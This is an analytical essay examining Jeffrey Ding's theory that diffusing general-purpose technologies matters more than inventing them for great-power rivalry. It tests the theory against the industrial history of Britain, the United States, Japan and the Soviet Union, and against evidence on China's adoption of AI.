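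The average lag was 42 years, but it fell from 130 years for spindles to 6 for the internet, and it fell faster in poor countries than in rich ones. The gap in intensity of use widened, however. The average country used spindles at about 83 per cent of the Western level, but the internet at only about 47 per cent. Between 1820 and 2000, the ratio of average income in Western countries to that elsewhere grew by a factor of 3.9. In Comin and Mestieri's model of economic growth, these differences in diffusion were enough to raise the ratio by a factor of 2.9. Lags accounted for much of the divergence in the nineteenth century, and intensity of use for the divergence in the twentieth.

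This supports Ding on a point that the example of A and B leaves out. Countries can receive a technology at nearly the same time and go on using it to very different extents, so a lead in diffusion may last longer than the example suggests. But the study can't show that diffusion matters more than invention. In Comin and Mestieri's model, new technologies appear in the world and no country gains by inventing them. They also compare the West with everyone else, and their Western group includes Britain, Germany, the United States and Japan, so the main result doesn't explain why one of these might overtake another.

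Valencia Caicedo and Maloney come closer to comparing the two abilities directly. They used the 1880 census to calculate the share of workers in each American county who were engineers, and counted the patents that people in each county obtained between 1890 and 1910. They treated patents as a sign of the ability to invent, and engineers as more a sign of the ability to adopt. Counties with more engineers in 1880 are richer today, even after allowing for literacy and the numbers of lawyers and doctors. Because prosperous places might have attracted engineers, Valencia Caicedo and Maloney also studied the colleges that an 1862 law helped to found. These colleges trained engineers, but their locations had little to do with local demand for engineers.

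Maloney and Valencia Caicedo estimate that an increase of one standard deviation in engineers, a large but not extreme difference between counties, goes with incomes about 10 per cent higher today. The same increase in patenting adds another 10 per cent. An earlier draft put the figure for engineers at 16 per cent, which would have made adopters look clearly more important than inventors, but with the later figure the two are about equal. *Engineering Growth* (2022), the published version, keeps the 10 per cent for engineers and adds that differences between countries in the share of engineers can explain about a quarter of the divergence in incomes within the Americas.

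The later estimates fit a modest version of Ding's argument, in which the ability to adopt technology matters about as much as the ability to invent it but gets less attention. Even that reading needs care, because engineers also invent, and counties with more engineers tended to produce more patents. American counties also share laws, a language and a market, so an invention in Ohio was available in Indiana. Rival great powers can try to withhold technology from one another, and comparing counties can't show how well that works.

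Ding told ECIPE that, according to 2015 research by Andrews, Criscuolo and Gal, innovations now spread faster between leading firms in different countries, but the gap between those firms and the rest of their own economies has widened. If so, faster spread across borders makes domestic diffusion more important, because rival countries start with nearly the same technology.

### Where the theory applies

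Ding restricts his theory to long-run productivity growth among advanced economies. He chose economic strength because it is the form of power that a state can most easily convert into others. In testimony to the USCC, Ding (2023) said that his analysis had less bearing on other ways science and technology give a country influence, and that it may be right to put innovation first when the question is prestige. Ding (2023) also told the Senate Intelligence Committee that his testimony concerned economic competition over AI more than other effects on national security. Diffusion theory does not cover the leverage that a state has over its customers when it alone can make a vital component, however badly it uses the component at home. It also does not cover the effect that a handful of advanced weapons may have before the economy has changed at all.

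Productivity also differs from economic size. The political scientist David Kang points out in Drezner and colleagues that China, with four times the population of the United States, needs only a quarter of the American output per person to have an equally large economy. Ding replies that a great power needs an economy that is both large and efficient, since a state with a huge population has to spend much of its income on welfare and domestic security. Spreading a technology well improves efficiency, but that alone would not make a country as small as Switzerland a great power.

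Innovation and diffusion often go together. Firms that do their own research tend to understand others' discoveries better, and good engineers both improve technologies and install them. If a country is about equally good at innovation and diffusion, counting its patents and famous laboratories gives a roughly accurate picture of its prospects. The choice of measure matters when a country is much better at one than the other. Ding (2024) argues in *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* that most assessments of China focus on its capacity to innovate and should give more weight to its capacity to diffuse technology. A country with a diffusion deficit, meaning that its ability to adopt technologies lags well behind its ability to invent them, will look stronger in assessments focused on innovation than its later growth justifies.

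## How well the record of three industrial revolutions supports the diffusion argument

Countries that invent a great deal usually also use new technology widely, so most of economic history fits both theories. In his Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers*, Ding (2021) looked for evidence in three periods that some historians call industrial revolutions: Britain's rise after 1780, the American rise before the First World War, and Japan's challenge to the United States in the late twentieth century. His 2024 book covers the same three cases and adds a statistical comparison of countries.

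### What each theory predicts

Ding compares the two theories in each period on timing, the source of the winner's advantage, the breadth of growth and the institutions that helped. For these cases, the theories predict roughly the following.

| Case | Leading-sector theory | Diffusion theory |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1780–1840 | Britain pulls ahead before 1800 on profits from new industries, above all cotton | Britain pulls ahead decades after the inventions, as many trades adopt machinery |
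| United States, 1870–1914 | Leadership goes to whoever dominates invention in steel, chemicals and electrical goods | Leadership goes to whoever adopts machine tools most widely, wherever engineers invent them |
| Japan, 1960–2000 | Dominance in chips and consumer electronics carries Japan past the United States | Japan falls short unless its other industries adopt computers as widely as American ones |

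Ding chose cases that ought to favour leading-sector theory, which he was arguing against. Political scientists call these "most-likely cases", and a theory's failure in one counts for more than a failure elsewhere because the conditions suit the theory best. British cotton and German chemicals are the standard examples of leading sectors. Ding rated the British and German cases as uncertain for his own diffusion theory. He rated Japan as a likely success for it, because other scholars had already established that Americans were ahead in using computers. Japan should therefore be an easy case for both theories.

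Ding compares the growth of each technology with the date when economic leadership changed hands, using adoption figures, exports, patents and histories written in each of the rival countries. But someone still has to decide which effects count as early or late. He admits that this leaves room for subjective interpretation, and that a researcher comparing two rival theories may pick the facts that suit one of them.

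### Britain: cotton or iron machinery?

Between the 1760s and the 1780s British inventors produced the spinning jenny, the water frame, James Watt's improved steam engine and Henry Cort's puddling process, a cheaper way to make wrought iron. Leading-sector theorists usually start with cotton. Its share of the value added by British industry rose from 2.6 per cent in 1770 to 17 per cent in 1801, and the economist Joseph Schumpeter thought the history of English industry from 1787 to 1842 was very nearly the history of cotton.

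In ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, Ding credits iron instead. As iron became cheaper, foundries developed tools, such as cylinder-boring machines, that let them build machinery for farming, food processing, printing and textiles. This change took decades, which is why Ding cares so much about when Britain moved ahead.

On the evidence in his thesis, Britain pulled ahead rather late. Dutch income per head was about 35 per cent above the British level in 1760, and Britain first overtook the Netherlands in 1808. By 1840 it was about 10 per cent ahead of the Netherlands and 75 per cent ahead of France. Britain's total factor productivity grew by only 0.3 per cent a year between 1780 and 1831, a rate at which it would double in about 230 years, and by 0.75 per cent a year between 1831 and 1873.

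These dates are less certain than Ding allows. The Dutch series before 1807 covers only Holland, the richest part of the country, and it has no figures for 1809 to 1814, so Britain may have passed the Netherlands as a whole some years earlier. Napoleon's wars and the blockade were also ruining Dutch trade at the time. The economic historian Paul Bairoch, whose estimates Paul Kennedy used, put British industrial output per head in 1800 at 16, on a scale where Britain in 1900 is 100, with Belgium at 10 and France at 9. Ding discounts Britain's lead over France because Bairoch's margin of error was 25 to 30 per cent. But the two countries would be equal only if the British figure were 28 per cent too high and the French one 28 per cent too low. Britain had probably begun to pull ahead of France by 1800, even if most of its lead came later.

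Steam power fits neither theory very well. Firms that built steam engines never accounted for more than 1 per cent of British industrial output between 1760 and 1860, too little for a leading sector. Nick von Tunzelmann calculated that steam added very little to productivity before 1830, so Ding sets it aside as a general-purpose technology that arrived too late to explain Britain's rise. However, if productivity grew fastest after 1831, some of that growth came when steam was beginning to matter, and timing alone can't show whether iron or steam was responsible.

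Ding's evidence on breadth is better. An input-output table for 1841, which records what 17 British industries bought from and sold to one another, shows that metal manufacture and metal goods had the strongest links with the rest. Mechanical techniques appear in almost half of the British patents issued between 1711 and 1850, while the textile industry accounts for 15 per cent. The patent comparison is weaker evidence than the table because it compares a technique with an industry, and a patent for a power loom falls into both categories.

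Economic historians have argued for decades about how broad British growth was. Peter Temin noted in 1997 that Britain continued to export many manufactures besides cloth and iron, and inferred that technical progress had been widespread. Knick Harley and Nicholas Crafts replied in 2000 that those exports were compatible with rapid progress in only a few industries. Cotton still made up nearly half of British exports in the 1830s, during the decades when Ding thinks iron machinery was taking effect. A reader who agrees with Harley and Crafts can therefore accept Ding's dates and still think he underrates cotton.

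Leading-sector theory also requires a country to keep its inventions from rivals for a while. Britain tried to do this by banning the export of most machinery from 1780 to 1825 and by trying to stop skilled artisans from leaving. But smugglers took machines out in pieces, and artisans emigrated even to countries at war with Britain. French manufacturers could get the most famous machines fairly easily. They had far more trouble with what the historian Peter Mathias called "diffused average technology", the ordinary equipment that somebody on the spot had to install, adjust and repair. Foreigners usually had to recruit British workers to learn these skills, so Britain had something like a temporary monopoly, but more in practical knowledge than in inventions.

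Ralf Meisenzahl and Joel Mokyr assembled a database of 759 British mechanics and engineers of the first industrial revolution, mostly people who improved and adapted machines that others had invented. They found that apprenticeship was the main form of training and that formal education played only a minor part. More than 40 per cent of the group never took out a patent. These findings support Ding's view that Britain depended on a broad supply of competent mechanics. France had a much better system of elite technical education, but through the mid-1830s only a third of graduates of its École Polytechnique went into private business.

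The database supports Ding's account of institutions less well. He stresses the mechanics' institutes and other societies that spread technical knowledge. Britain had 1,020 of these by the middle of the nineteenth century, with around 200,000 members. But many dated from the 1820s or later, when British industry was already surging, so they could have been a result of industrialisation as much as a cause. Apprenticeship, which was much older, is less open to this objection. Meisenzahl and Mokyr also found that many of their mechanics profited from secrecy and from being first to the market, which seems closer to leading-sector theory on a small scale.

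### The United States: machine tools against German dyes

German firms dominated synthetic dyes, the most science-based industry of the late nineteenth century, and by 1914 they made nearly nine-tenths of the world's supply. Yet the United States replaced Britain as the economic leader, and German income per head was still below Britain's in 1913.

Ding attributes the American rise mostly to machine tools, such as lathes, milling machines and grinders, which cut metal to shape. Nathan Rosenberg pointed out in 1963 that makers of guns, sewing machines and bicycles all shaped metal in much the same ways, so a milling machine developed for one trade was soon useful in another. American factories used such tools to produce interchangeable parts, which workers could assemble without filing each one to fit. In Ding's account, no country monopolised the invention of machine tools, but Americans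 adopted them most widely. By 1907, machine intensity, roughly machinery per worker, was over twice as high in the United States as in Britain or Germany.

The United States also trained people to use the machines. It had 6 engineering schools in 1862, when Congress passed the college law that Valencia Caicedo and Maloney studied, and 126 in 1917. Germany had better research chemists, but most American manufacturers needed people who could lay out a workshop and keep its tools accurate.

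As evidence that growth was broad, Ding cites estimates of how much the "great inventions", the industries built around electricity, the internal combustion engine, chemicals and modern communications, contributed to American productivity growth. Between 1899 and 1909 they contributed only 29 per cent. This is a problem for leading-sector theory, because they include nearly all the leading sectors it proposes for the period. But growth can be broad without having a common source. Gerben Bakker, Nicholas Crafts and Pieter Woltjer, who studied American productivity from 1899 to 1941, agreed that a few leading sectors had not produced most of the growth. They also rejected the idea that one dominant technology, such as electricity, had raised productivity across the economy, and found many different sources of innovation. Diffusion theory requires something closer to the single, widely shared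 source that they rejected.

Ding attributes America's overtaking of Britain to machine tools rather than electricity, the usual example of a general-purpose technology. American factories had barely begun to use electricity by 1899, so it came too late to explain the change. Ding points this out himself, and says the same of chemicals. He was right to exclude electricity, but his theory allows a lag of several decades, which gives him many earlier technologies to choose from. His choice of machine tools is open to suspicion because at least one of those technologies would probably have fitted.

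A larger problem is that manufacturing may not explain how the United States overtook Britain. The economic historian Stephen Broadberry calculated in 1998 that output per worker in American manufacturing was already roughly twice the British level around 1870 and remained so in the years before the First World War. He found that the United States overtook Britain in the economy as a whole mainly because workers left farming for more productive jobs and because its services improved relative to British ones. If Broadberry is right, machine tools help explain why American factories were ahead but explain much less of the overtaking. Ding could reply that factory-made reapers and typewriters changed farms and offices too. This is plausible, but machine intensity in manufacturing is not evidence for it.

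Americans also had abundant land, timber and coal and comparatively few workers, so machinery became profitable sooner for them. Some historians think British firms mechanised slowly because that made sense given their resources. If so, more engineering schools would have made less difference in Britain than Ding's explanation suggests.

Leading-sector theory also does not necessarily imply that Germany should have become the economic leader. Its advocates usually name Germany and the United States together as the countries that took the lead from Britain. Their lists of leading sectors for the period include steel, electricity and sometimes cars, and American firms were strong in all three. Few leading-sector theorists would deny that a country can dominate one science-based sector, as Germany did with dyes, without becoming the economic leader.

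### Japan: the challenger that did not overtake

Japan is the most useful of the three cases because invention and diffusion seemed to predict different outcomes. In the 1980s Japanese firms led the world in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected Japan to become the leading economy. In an interview published by EIG (2024), an American think tank, Ding said that Japanese productivity rose from around 30 per cent of the American level to within 5 per cent of it. Japan then stopped catching up, and its total factor productivity growth fell from 2.4 per cent a year between 1983 and 1991 to 0.2 per cent a year between 1991 and 2000.

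Ding attributes this to American firms' wider use of computers outside the industries that made them, a gap that grew during the 1990s. American universities had expanded computer science into a separate discipline and trained many more people who could write and adapt software, while Japan, in his account, was slower to widen its pool of software engineers. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, writing in Drezner and colleagues, think the case strongly supports diffusion theory. It counters the argument that countries with an early monopoly also tend to spread a technology widely, since Japan had the first advantage without the second.

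The timing of Japan's slowdown fits the diffusion argument less well than the outcome does. Japanese share prices began to collapse in 1990, and land prices followed. Banks then kept lending to firms that could not repay them, which tied up workers and capital in bad businesses. American productivity growth did not speed up until around 1995. A shortage of software engineers can help explain why Japan missed that later boom, but it does not easily explain why Japanese productivity growth fell so sharply just after 1991.

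Leading-sector theorists can also explain the American recovery. Sangbae Kim and Jeffrey Hart attributed it to "Wintelism", named after Windows and Intel. American firms controlled the operating system and the microprocessor, on which everyone else's hardware depended, and took much of the profit. On this view, the United States regained the lead in the sectors that mattered, while Japan was left making memory chips and televisions. The argument is less convincing because it was made in hindsight; in 1985, memory chips looked like the sector to lead. Americans in the 1990s were ahead both in inventing the most profitable parts of computing and in using computers, so their success fits both theories. Japan's earlier failure to turn its lead in electronics into broader growth is better evidence for Ding.

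In Drezner and colleagues, the political scientist David Kang doubts that Japan could ever have overtaken the United States, whatever it did with computers. He puts the 1990s populations at 130 million for Japan and 350 million for the United States, so Japan would have needed nearly three times the American income per head. But the United States had only about 250 million people in 1990, so Japan would have needed about twice the American level, which was still out of reach.

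Ding replies that Japan ranked among the six strongest powers on a measure that combines the size of an economy with its efficiency, and that its challenge was "very real". He writes that in the first half of the 1990s Japanese GDP per head peaked at around 85 per cent of the American figure and total GDP at 71 per cent. These figures are inconsistent, because a country with half as many people and 85 per cent of the income per head has an economy about 43 per cent as large. Japan's economy reached 71 per cent of the American total only when converted into dollars at the yen's very strong exchange rate of the mid-1990s. Ding's claim that Japan nearly matched American efficiency is well supported, but Kang has the stronger argument on total size.

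Kang also blames culture, by which he means a country's politics, its institutions and its people's sense of urgency. Between 1990 and 2019 the Japanese economy grew by 0.97 per cent a year, from $4.7 trillion to $6.2 trillion after inflation. At 3 per cent a year it would have reached about $11 trillion. Kang thinks this lost growth reflects an unwillingness to reform the economy, and finds it more revealing than any difference in diffusion. Ding's published reply does not address this. The two explanations may overlap, since a society that puts off reform may also be slow to change its universities and offices. In that case, slow diffusion is partly a result of the reluctance to reform.

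### The Soviet Union: many inventions, little spread

Ding has since added the Soviet Union, where the gap between invention and use was much clearer. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024) describes how, between 1950 and 1970, Western observers overrated the country when they judged it by the first satellite and other celebrated scientific and technical achievements. Its ordinary industries were slow to adopt new methods, including those that Soviet engineers had pioneered.

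Steel is the usual example. In continuous casting, molten steel solidifies as a long moving strand, so the mill doesn't have to cast separate ingots and reheat them. Soviet plants were among the first to use the process on an industrial scale, in the 1950s, but in 1980 it accounted for 10.7 per cent of Soviet steel, against 59 per cent in Japan.

American steelmakers used continuous casting for only about a fifth of their output in 1980, which put them closer to the Soviet Union than to Japan, but that does not mean the American economy was bad at adopting technology in general. Continuous casting is also useful only for casting metal, so it is not a general-purpose technology. The broader record of Soviet industry supports Ding's case better than this one process does.

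The Soviet example also raises a problem for Ding's emphasis on skills. Soviet colleges turned out far more engineers each year than American ones, but factory managers lacked a reason to use them well. Planners gave managers bonuses for meeting output targets, which managers risked missing if they stopped a production line to install new equipment. Soviet experience therefore supports the claim that invention without diffusion brings little economic power, but it also suggests that a large supply of engineers is not enough when firms gain nothing by changing.

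### A test across more countries

In the book's statistical chapter, Ding looks beyond great powers to a larger sample of countries and finds that those with better skill infrastructure for software engineering also computerise more. Wei and Solingen, in Drezner and colleagues, describe the historical cases as a check on whether the theory works within each country and the statistics as a check on whether it applies more generally.

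The statistical result covers only the part of the theory that links training to computer use. It does not show whether computer use raises productivity or helps one country overtake another. Computer use may also partly cause training, since firms that already own many computers hire programmers, and universities respond by opening more courses. To separate the two effects, researchers would need something that increased training in some countries for reasons unrelated to their demand for computers, much as Valencia Caicedo and Maloney used the placement of American colleges.

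A study that the Foreign Policy Research Institute cites comes closer to comparing invention with diffusion. It found that measures of how broadly countries shared information about new products and processes tracked later changes in productivity better than research spending or patenting rates did. This is useful support because it concerns productivity itself, but sharing information is only one part of diffusion, and firms may not act on what they learn.

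### How far three cases can carry the theory

Three cases cannot rule out many rival explanations, since the countries differed in population, natural resources, wars and banking systems as well as in their use of technology. Ding also chose periods that had both a technological revolution and a serious contest for economic leadership, which some methodologists consider the worst error in choosing cases. He replies that he wants to find out how power transitions happen, not to estimate how much a given amount of technical change raises their odds, and that they are so rare that a random sample would contain hardly any.

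This is a reasonable defence of studying these periods, but it makes Ding's argument depend entirely on how well he traces the causes within them. It also leaves out cases that could weaken his theory, in which a great power spreads a general-purpose technology faster than its rivals and still fails to overtake them. Wei and Solingen note in Drezner and colleagues that the countries best at diffusion do not always become dominant. Ding would exclude small countries, because his theory does not predict that diffusion will make them dominant, but a large country that failed to become dominant would be harder to dismiss.

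The cases also depend on which technologies count as general-purpose, and experts disagree about that. The economic historian Alexander Field compared eleven studies and found that they listed 26 different technologies, but only steam, electricity and information technology appeared in all eleven. Ding found similar disagreement among leading-sector theorists. Five of their works proposed 15 leading sectors, and only cotton textiles and chemicals were in all five.

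Steam and electricity, however, play only a minor part in Ding's explanations of the rise of Britain and the United States. He relies instead on iron machinery and machine tools, about which there is less agreement. Of his three cases, only Japan's rise is explained mainly by a technology that appears on all eleven lists. He has historical reasons for each choice, and he excludes the car because it has too few distinct uses. But his choices matter for readers who come to the theory through comparisons between AI and electricity, because in Ding's own history electricity did not cause the United States to overtake Britain.

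*The Rise and Fall of Technological Leadership* (Ding 2024) starts from the finding that countries succeed when their institutions fit the demands of a new technology. Wei and Solingen object that Ding recognises good institutions by their results, and this objection applies to fit as well as to skills. Britain's informal apprenticeships and America's engineering colleges can both count as a good fit because both countries succeeded. If France had overtaken Britain, historians could easily have credited the École Polytechnique.

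Drezner objects that nobody can identify general-purpose technologies beforehand, and points out that green technologies could yet prove more widespread than AI. This raises a similar doubt about Ding's choice of technologies. Ding replies with Sergio Petralia's patent counts, which could also help to check Ding's history. A researcher could rank technologies using only patents issued before 1880, without considering which countries later grew, and see whether machine tools came near the top. If they did, it would be much harder to argue that Ding chose them because they fitted his theory.

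## The case that China is weak at spreading new technology

Jeffrey Ding's assessment of China depends on which statistics he counts as signs of diffusion, just as much as his history depends on which technologies he counts as general-purpose. He thinks most analysts barely look at diffusion. In *China's Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies* (Ding, 2023), he told the USCC that its 2022 report to Congress used the word "innovation" 146 times and "diffusion" twice.

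### How Ding measured the deficit

Ding started from the Global Innovation Index, a yearly ranking of countries by the World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency. The 2020 index ranked 131 economies on about 80 indicators. Ding sorted indicators into an innovation group and a diffusion group rather than using the overall ranking. The innovation group included the quality of a country's three best universities and the research spending of its top three firms. The diffusion group held indicators that tend to accompany an ability to adopt new methods, such as how closely firms and universities work together. He then took the simple average of each country's world ranks in each group.

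| Average world rank, 2020 | Innovation | Diffusion | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 13.8 | 47.2 | 33.4 |
| United States | 11.9 | 26.9 | 15.0 |

China's average rank was within two places of the United States' on innovation but about 20 places behind it on diffusion. The United States also ranked lower on diffusion than on innovation, so a drop between the two averages does not by itself show that a country is weak at diffusion. Ding's argument depends on China's drop being more than twice as large.

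He supports the averages with figures on digital technology. In 2017 the International Telecommunication Union, another UN agency, ranked countries by people's access to and use of communications technology. China came 83rd, 67 places behind the United States. Ding (2023), in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, adds that cloud adoption among American firms averaged over 85 per cent in 2018, more than double the Chinese rate. Cloud computing means renting computing power and software over the internet, and firms that do not use it will usually find it harder to build AI into their business. Ding also cites Chinese industry reports from 2019 and 2020 as evidence that firms were slow to adopt industrial robots, smart sensors and factory software.

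Ding accepts that mobile payments and high-speed rail spread successfully in China but considers them atypical. Two companies put payment apps on nearly everyone's phone, and the state built the railways, so neither success required thousands of firms to reorganise their work. This distinction is fair for factory software but less convincing for AI. If AI reaches most users as a finished product, as Teddy Collins suggested to Ding, the payment apps may be the better guide to how fast China will adopt it.

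### Why China might adopt slowly

Ding told Kuo (2025), in *Transcript*, that technological leadership depends on strong channels between a country's "Silicon Valleys" and its "Iowa Cities" (he grew up in Iowa City). He thinks the channel between universities and firms is weak in China. From 2015 to 2019, the United States produced more than twice as many AI papers as China with authors from both a company and a university. In 2019, China's state news agency, Xinhua, listed the lack of technical exchange between universities and industry among five weaknesses in the country's supply of AI talent. Joint papers are an incomplete measure of such links, since an engineer who leaves a university laboratory to install software in a factory may never publish anything.

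Small firms have also been slow to go digital. In his Senate testimony, Ding described an "implementation gap" in China, meaning that language models were not yet cheap enough for small and medium-sized businesses to use profitably. Slow digitisation is partly the same thing as the diffusion deficit, so it can't fully explain it. But it can help explain why AI in particular might spread slowly, because a workshop that keeps its orders on paper has little data for a model to use. Some of these firms may have had good reason to wait, since labour-saving software takes longer to pay for itself where wages are low, much as machinery did in nineteenth-century Britain.

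Another proposed cause is that Chinese banks and officials favour state-owned firms, which tend to get credit and contracts more easily. This leaves private firms with less money for new equipment and state-owned firms with less competitive pressure to change. But Beijing can also instruct state-owned firms to adopt a technology whether or not it is profitable, so state ownership could either speed or slow the spread of AI.

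The central government also favours particular projects and companies. In 2017 it made the "AI 2.0" initiative one of its 16 science and technology megaprojects, and it named the national champions that Graham Allison and Eric Schmidt listed. Officials in the capital are badly placed to know what a furniture maker needs from AI, and a policy built around a few champions gives them little reason to find out. In his reply in Drezner and colleagues, Ding suggests that decentralised systems might respond better when the demand for skills shifts, though he offers this as something to investigate. China's new AI degree is a partial counterexample, because universities around the country quickly began to offer it after the education ministry approved it in 2018.

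### Ordinary engineers in the two countries

In his 2024 book, Ding concluded that the United States was "better positioned to develop the skill infrastructure suitable for AI". Allison and Schmidt had treated China's huge number of computer science graduates as an advantage, but Ding objects that such counts don't reflect how well the graduates were taught. He cites a 2019 study by Prashant Loyalka and colleagues, who gave the same test to final-year computer science students in four countries. The Americans scored well above the Chinese.

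For AI, Ding counts the universities that employ at least one researcher who has published at least one paper at a leading AI conference. By this minimum standard, he found 159 in the United States and 29 in China for 2020 and 2021.

The difference is large, but publishing at a top conference is an odd standard for someone who wants more engineers of average skill. It is a sign of research, which Ding himself treats as a poor guide to diffusion. Most American community colleges would fail the test, although he wants the government to support them because they can train people to apply AI. The count also doesn't adjust for size, and 29 large Chinese universities might well train more engineers than 29 American ones. It does suggest that fewer universities in China than in the United States had teachers in touch with current AI research.

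Ding's evidence on school funding bears more directly on how widely skills are spread. In 2018 China spent a smaller share of its GDP on public education than Brazil, Malaysia, Mexico or South Africa, but a far larger share on research and development. Specialists he cites think this may be because education takes longer to produce visible technological progress. Other researchers found that the government had neglected the low share of people who complete upper secondary school, possibly because the education ministry overstated that share.

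The AI degree may since have had an effect that Ding's figures don't show. Nearly all of them cover the period before 2022, the earliest that students who began a four-year course in 2018 could graduate. In a survey of students and workers in computer vision published in February 2021, only 7 per cent had studied for the degree. Ding told the USCC that it was too early to judge such efforts.

### What an average of ranks can hide

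Averaging ranks is easy to understand and treats both countries alike, but a few very low ranks can change the result a lot. A country that ranks 20th on nine indicators and 120th on a tenth has an average rank of 30, though it did better than that on nine of the ten. Ranks also hide the size of the gaps between scores. If forty countries have nearly the same score, a trivial difference can lower a country's rank by almost forty places, while a large gap between first and second lowers it by only one.

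China has several such low ranks. WIPO placed it 107th in 2023 for contributions per person to GitHub, an American website where programmers share code, and 82nd for inflows of foreign direct investment as a share of GDP. GitHub is a doubtful measure for a country whose programmers also use Chinese sites. Foreign investment probably brings in new techniques, but a very large economy usually receives less of it relative to its size than a small one. Size helps China on some of Ding's innovation indicators, because a country of 1.4 billion people can have three excellent universities and three firms with enormous research budgets while most of its universities and firms are mediocre. This is Ding's point, but it also means that any very large country will probably look better at inventing than at adopting. The American drop of 15 places is consistent with this. China's drop is 33 places, but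 the 18-place difference between the two is perhaps a fairer estimate of China's particular problem.

People can also disagree about which indicators measure diffusion. WIPO (2018) ranked China first for firms offering formal training and third for high-tech imports. Both look like signs of diffusion, since firms import advanced equipment to use it and train people to work with it. Someone who gave weight to these indicators would find a smaller deficit than someone who relied on foreign investment and regulatory quality.

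Some of the inputs are opinions. WIPO marks several indicators in its country profiles as survey questions, including, in the 2020 index, cooperation between universities and firms. Executives rated their own countries, so a Chinese executive and a Swiss one who gave the same answer may have had quite different standards in mind. Ding also applied his method to the World Economic Forum's Global Competitiveness Index. This cross-check is not fully independent, because WIPO took some of its survey answers from the Forum's own poll of executives.

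An average rank of 47 among 131 economies was respectable for a country whose income per head was close to the world average. Liu (2026), in *保持全球前十 全球创新指数折射中国创新活力*, quotes WIPO's chief economist, Carsten Fink, as saying that China's overall position is far above what one would expect from its GDP per head. One could therefore call Ding's result an innovation surplus, because China adopts technology roughly as one would expect of a middle-income country but invents like a rich one. His advice not to forecast growth from patents and famous laboratories holds under either description. But "deficit" suggests that China is failing at something, and the ranks alone do not show that.

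China's growth record points the same way. In Drezner and colleagues, David Kang cites a figure from Ding's book that rising total factor productivity accounted for 78 per cent of Chinese economic growth between 1978 and 2007. Market reforms and the movement of workers off farms produced part of this, but much of it must have come from techniques that richer countries already used. Ding told the USCC that, by one estimate, even high-income countries owe 93 per cent of their productivity gains to knowledge from abroad. China's productivity could not have risen so fast unless the country was fairly good at adopting technology, so Ding's comparison with the Soviet Union fits those decades poorly. China may have become worse at adopting technology since then, or its firms may find computers and software harder to absorb than earlier machinery.

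A more practical difficulty is that the data are old. The cloud figures are from 2018, the joint papers from 2015 to 2019 and the averages from 2020. When Ding restated his case for the Foreign Policy Research Institute in September 2024, he still cited the 2017 index, which ranked China 83rd in digital technology. That index also mainly covered access and use by individuals and households, including telephone subscriptions, and included very little about firms. None of these figures covers the years since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so they are evidence about how well China spread earlier digital technology.

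### Whether the deficit has narrowed

China rose from 14th in WIPO's overall ranking in 2020 to 10th in 2025. It was still 10th in 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China Retains 10th Spot in WIPO Ranking of World’s Most Innovative Economies* (2026). The overall ranking combines invention and adoption, so the rise doesn't show whether China's deficit in adoption relative to invention shrank or grew.

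WIPO's broad categories of indicators are somewhat more informative. Its *Global Innovation Index 2024* (2024) ranks China 5th on infrastructure, which includes access to digital networks as well as electricity and investment, up from 29th in 2018. Over the same period, China rose from 70th to 44th on institutions, which include the quality of regulation. It barely moved on human capital and research, from 23rd to 22nd, and slipped from 9th to 11th on business sophistication, which includes links between firms and universities. Chinese firms probably have better networks than when Ding made his measurement, but there is less evidence of improvement in the skills and links he cares about.

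China has also improved at inventing technology. Bela reports in *Does Switzerland beat China in innovation?* that China rose from third place in knowledge and technology outputs in 2024 to first in 2025, largely because of its scientific papers, patent applications and high-tech exports. If a country gets better at both adopting and inventing technology, the gap between the two need not shrink.

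These movements are only a rough guide. WIPO warns in its *GII 2025 results* (2025) that changes to the index affect comparisons over time, and its *Global Innovation Index 2026* (2026) adds another indicator, on foreign investment in research and high-tech facilities. To measure how much the deficit has changed, a researcher would have to repeat Ding's sorting on a later edition, using only the indicators that appear in both editions.

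Ding has had to revise his view of Chinese invention more than his view of Chinese diffusion. In 2023 he told the Senate committee that China trailed its rivals in large language models by "years, not months". Dan Wang estimates the gap at six to nine months, which makes Ding's judgement badly out of date. Ding's case now depends more on the diffusion argument, because he can no longer expect China to be far behind at the frontier.

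Jeffrey Ding became more tentative about diffusion in the spring of 2025. He told the student journalist Kevin Wang (2025), in *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, that despite the excitement about DeepSeek it was too early to say how well China would adopt AI at scale. Many Chinese companies were not yet using cloud services, he said, and he still thought the United States had more institutions able to train ordinary AI engineers. He sounded surer in October 2025, when he replied to his reviewers in Drezner and colleagues and called the United States "well positioned to win" the race to spread AI.

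He gave no new ranks or cloud figures on either occasion, so his confidence still rests mostly on the older evidence. His 2025 claim was about which country has the better institutions for spreading AI over several decades, so Chinese firms could be adopting AI faster than American ones today without proving him wrong. But a lead lasting many years would be hard to reconcile with his account of skills.

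## The case that China is now ahead in putting AI to use, and what adoption data show

Some analysts accept Jeffrey Ding's theory but reverse his verdict on China. They think China is now better than the United States at spreading AI through its economy. The Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen* discusses a paper that Chen wrote with Meg Rithmire. The interviewer takes the paper's main argument to be that American talk of an "AI race" has obscured what the two countries are competing over. The HBS AI Institute's *The AI Race Goes Global*, a summary of the same paper, says Washington is debating whether to review powerful models before release, while China is asking how quickly it can build AI into production.

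Eric Schmidt has also moved toward this view. He and Selina Xu argue that artificial general intelligence distracts American technology firms while China gives priority to near-term uses, according to *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS. If they are right, the United States is the country with a diffusion deficit. An August 2026 Council on Foreign Relations podcast makes that claim in its title, *The U.S. Is Good at Building AI, but Bad at Using It*. Data newer than Ding's could well support a different conclusion.

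### What Beijing has asked for

On 26 August 2025, China's cabinet, the State Council, published its main plan for AI adoption, *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually called "AI Plus" in English. The plan covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The government wants the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, such as planning and booking a trip.) By 2035 the government expects China to have "fully entered" a new stage of development based on AI.

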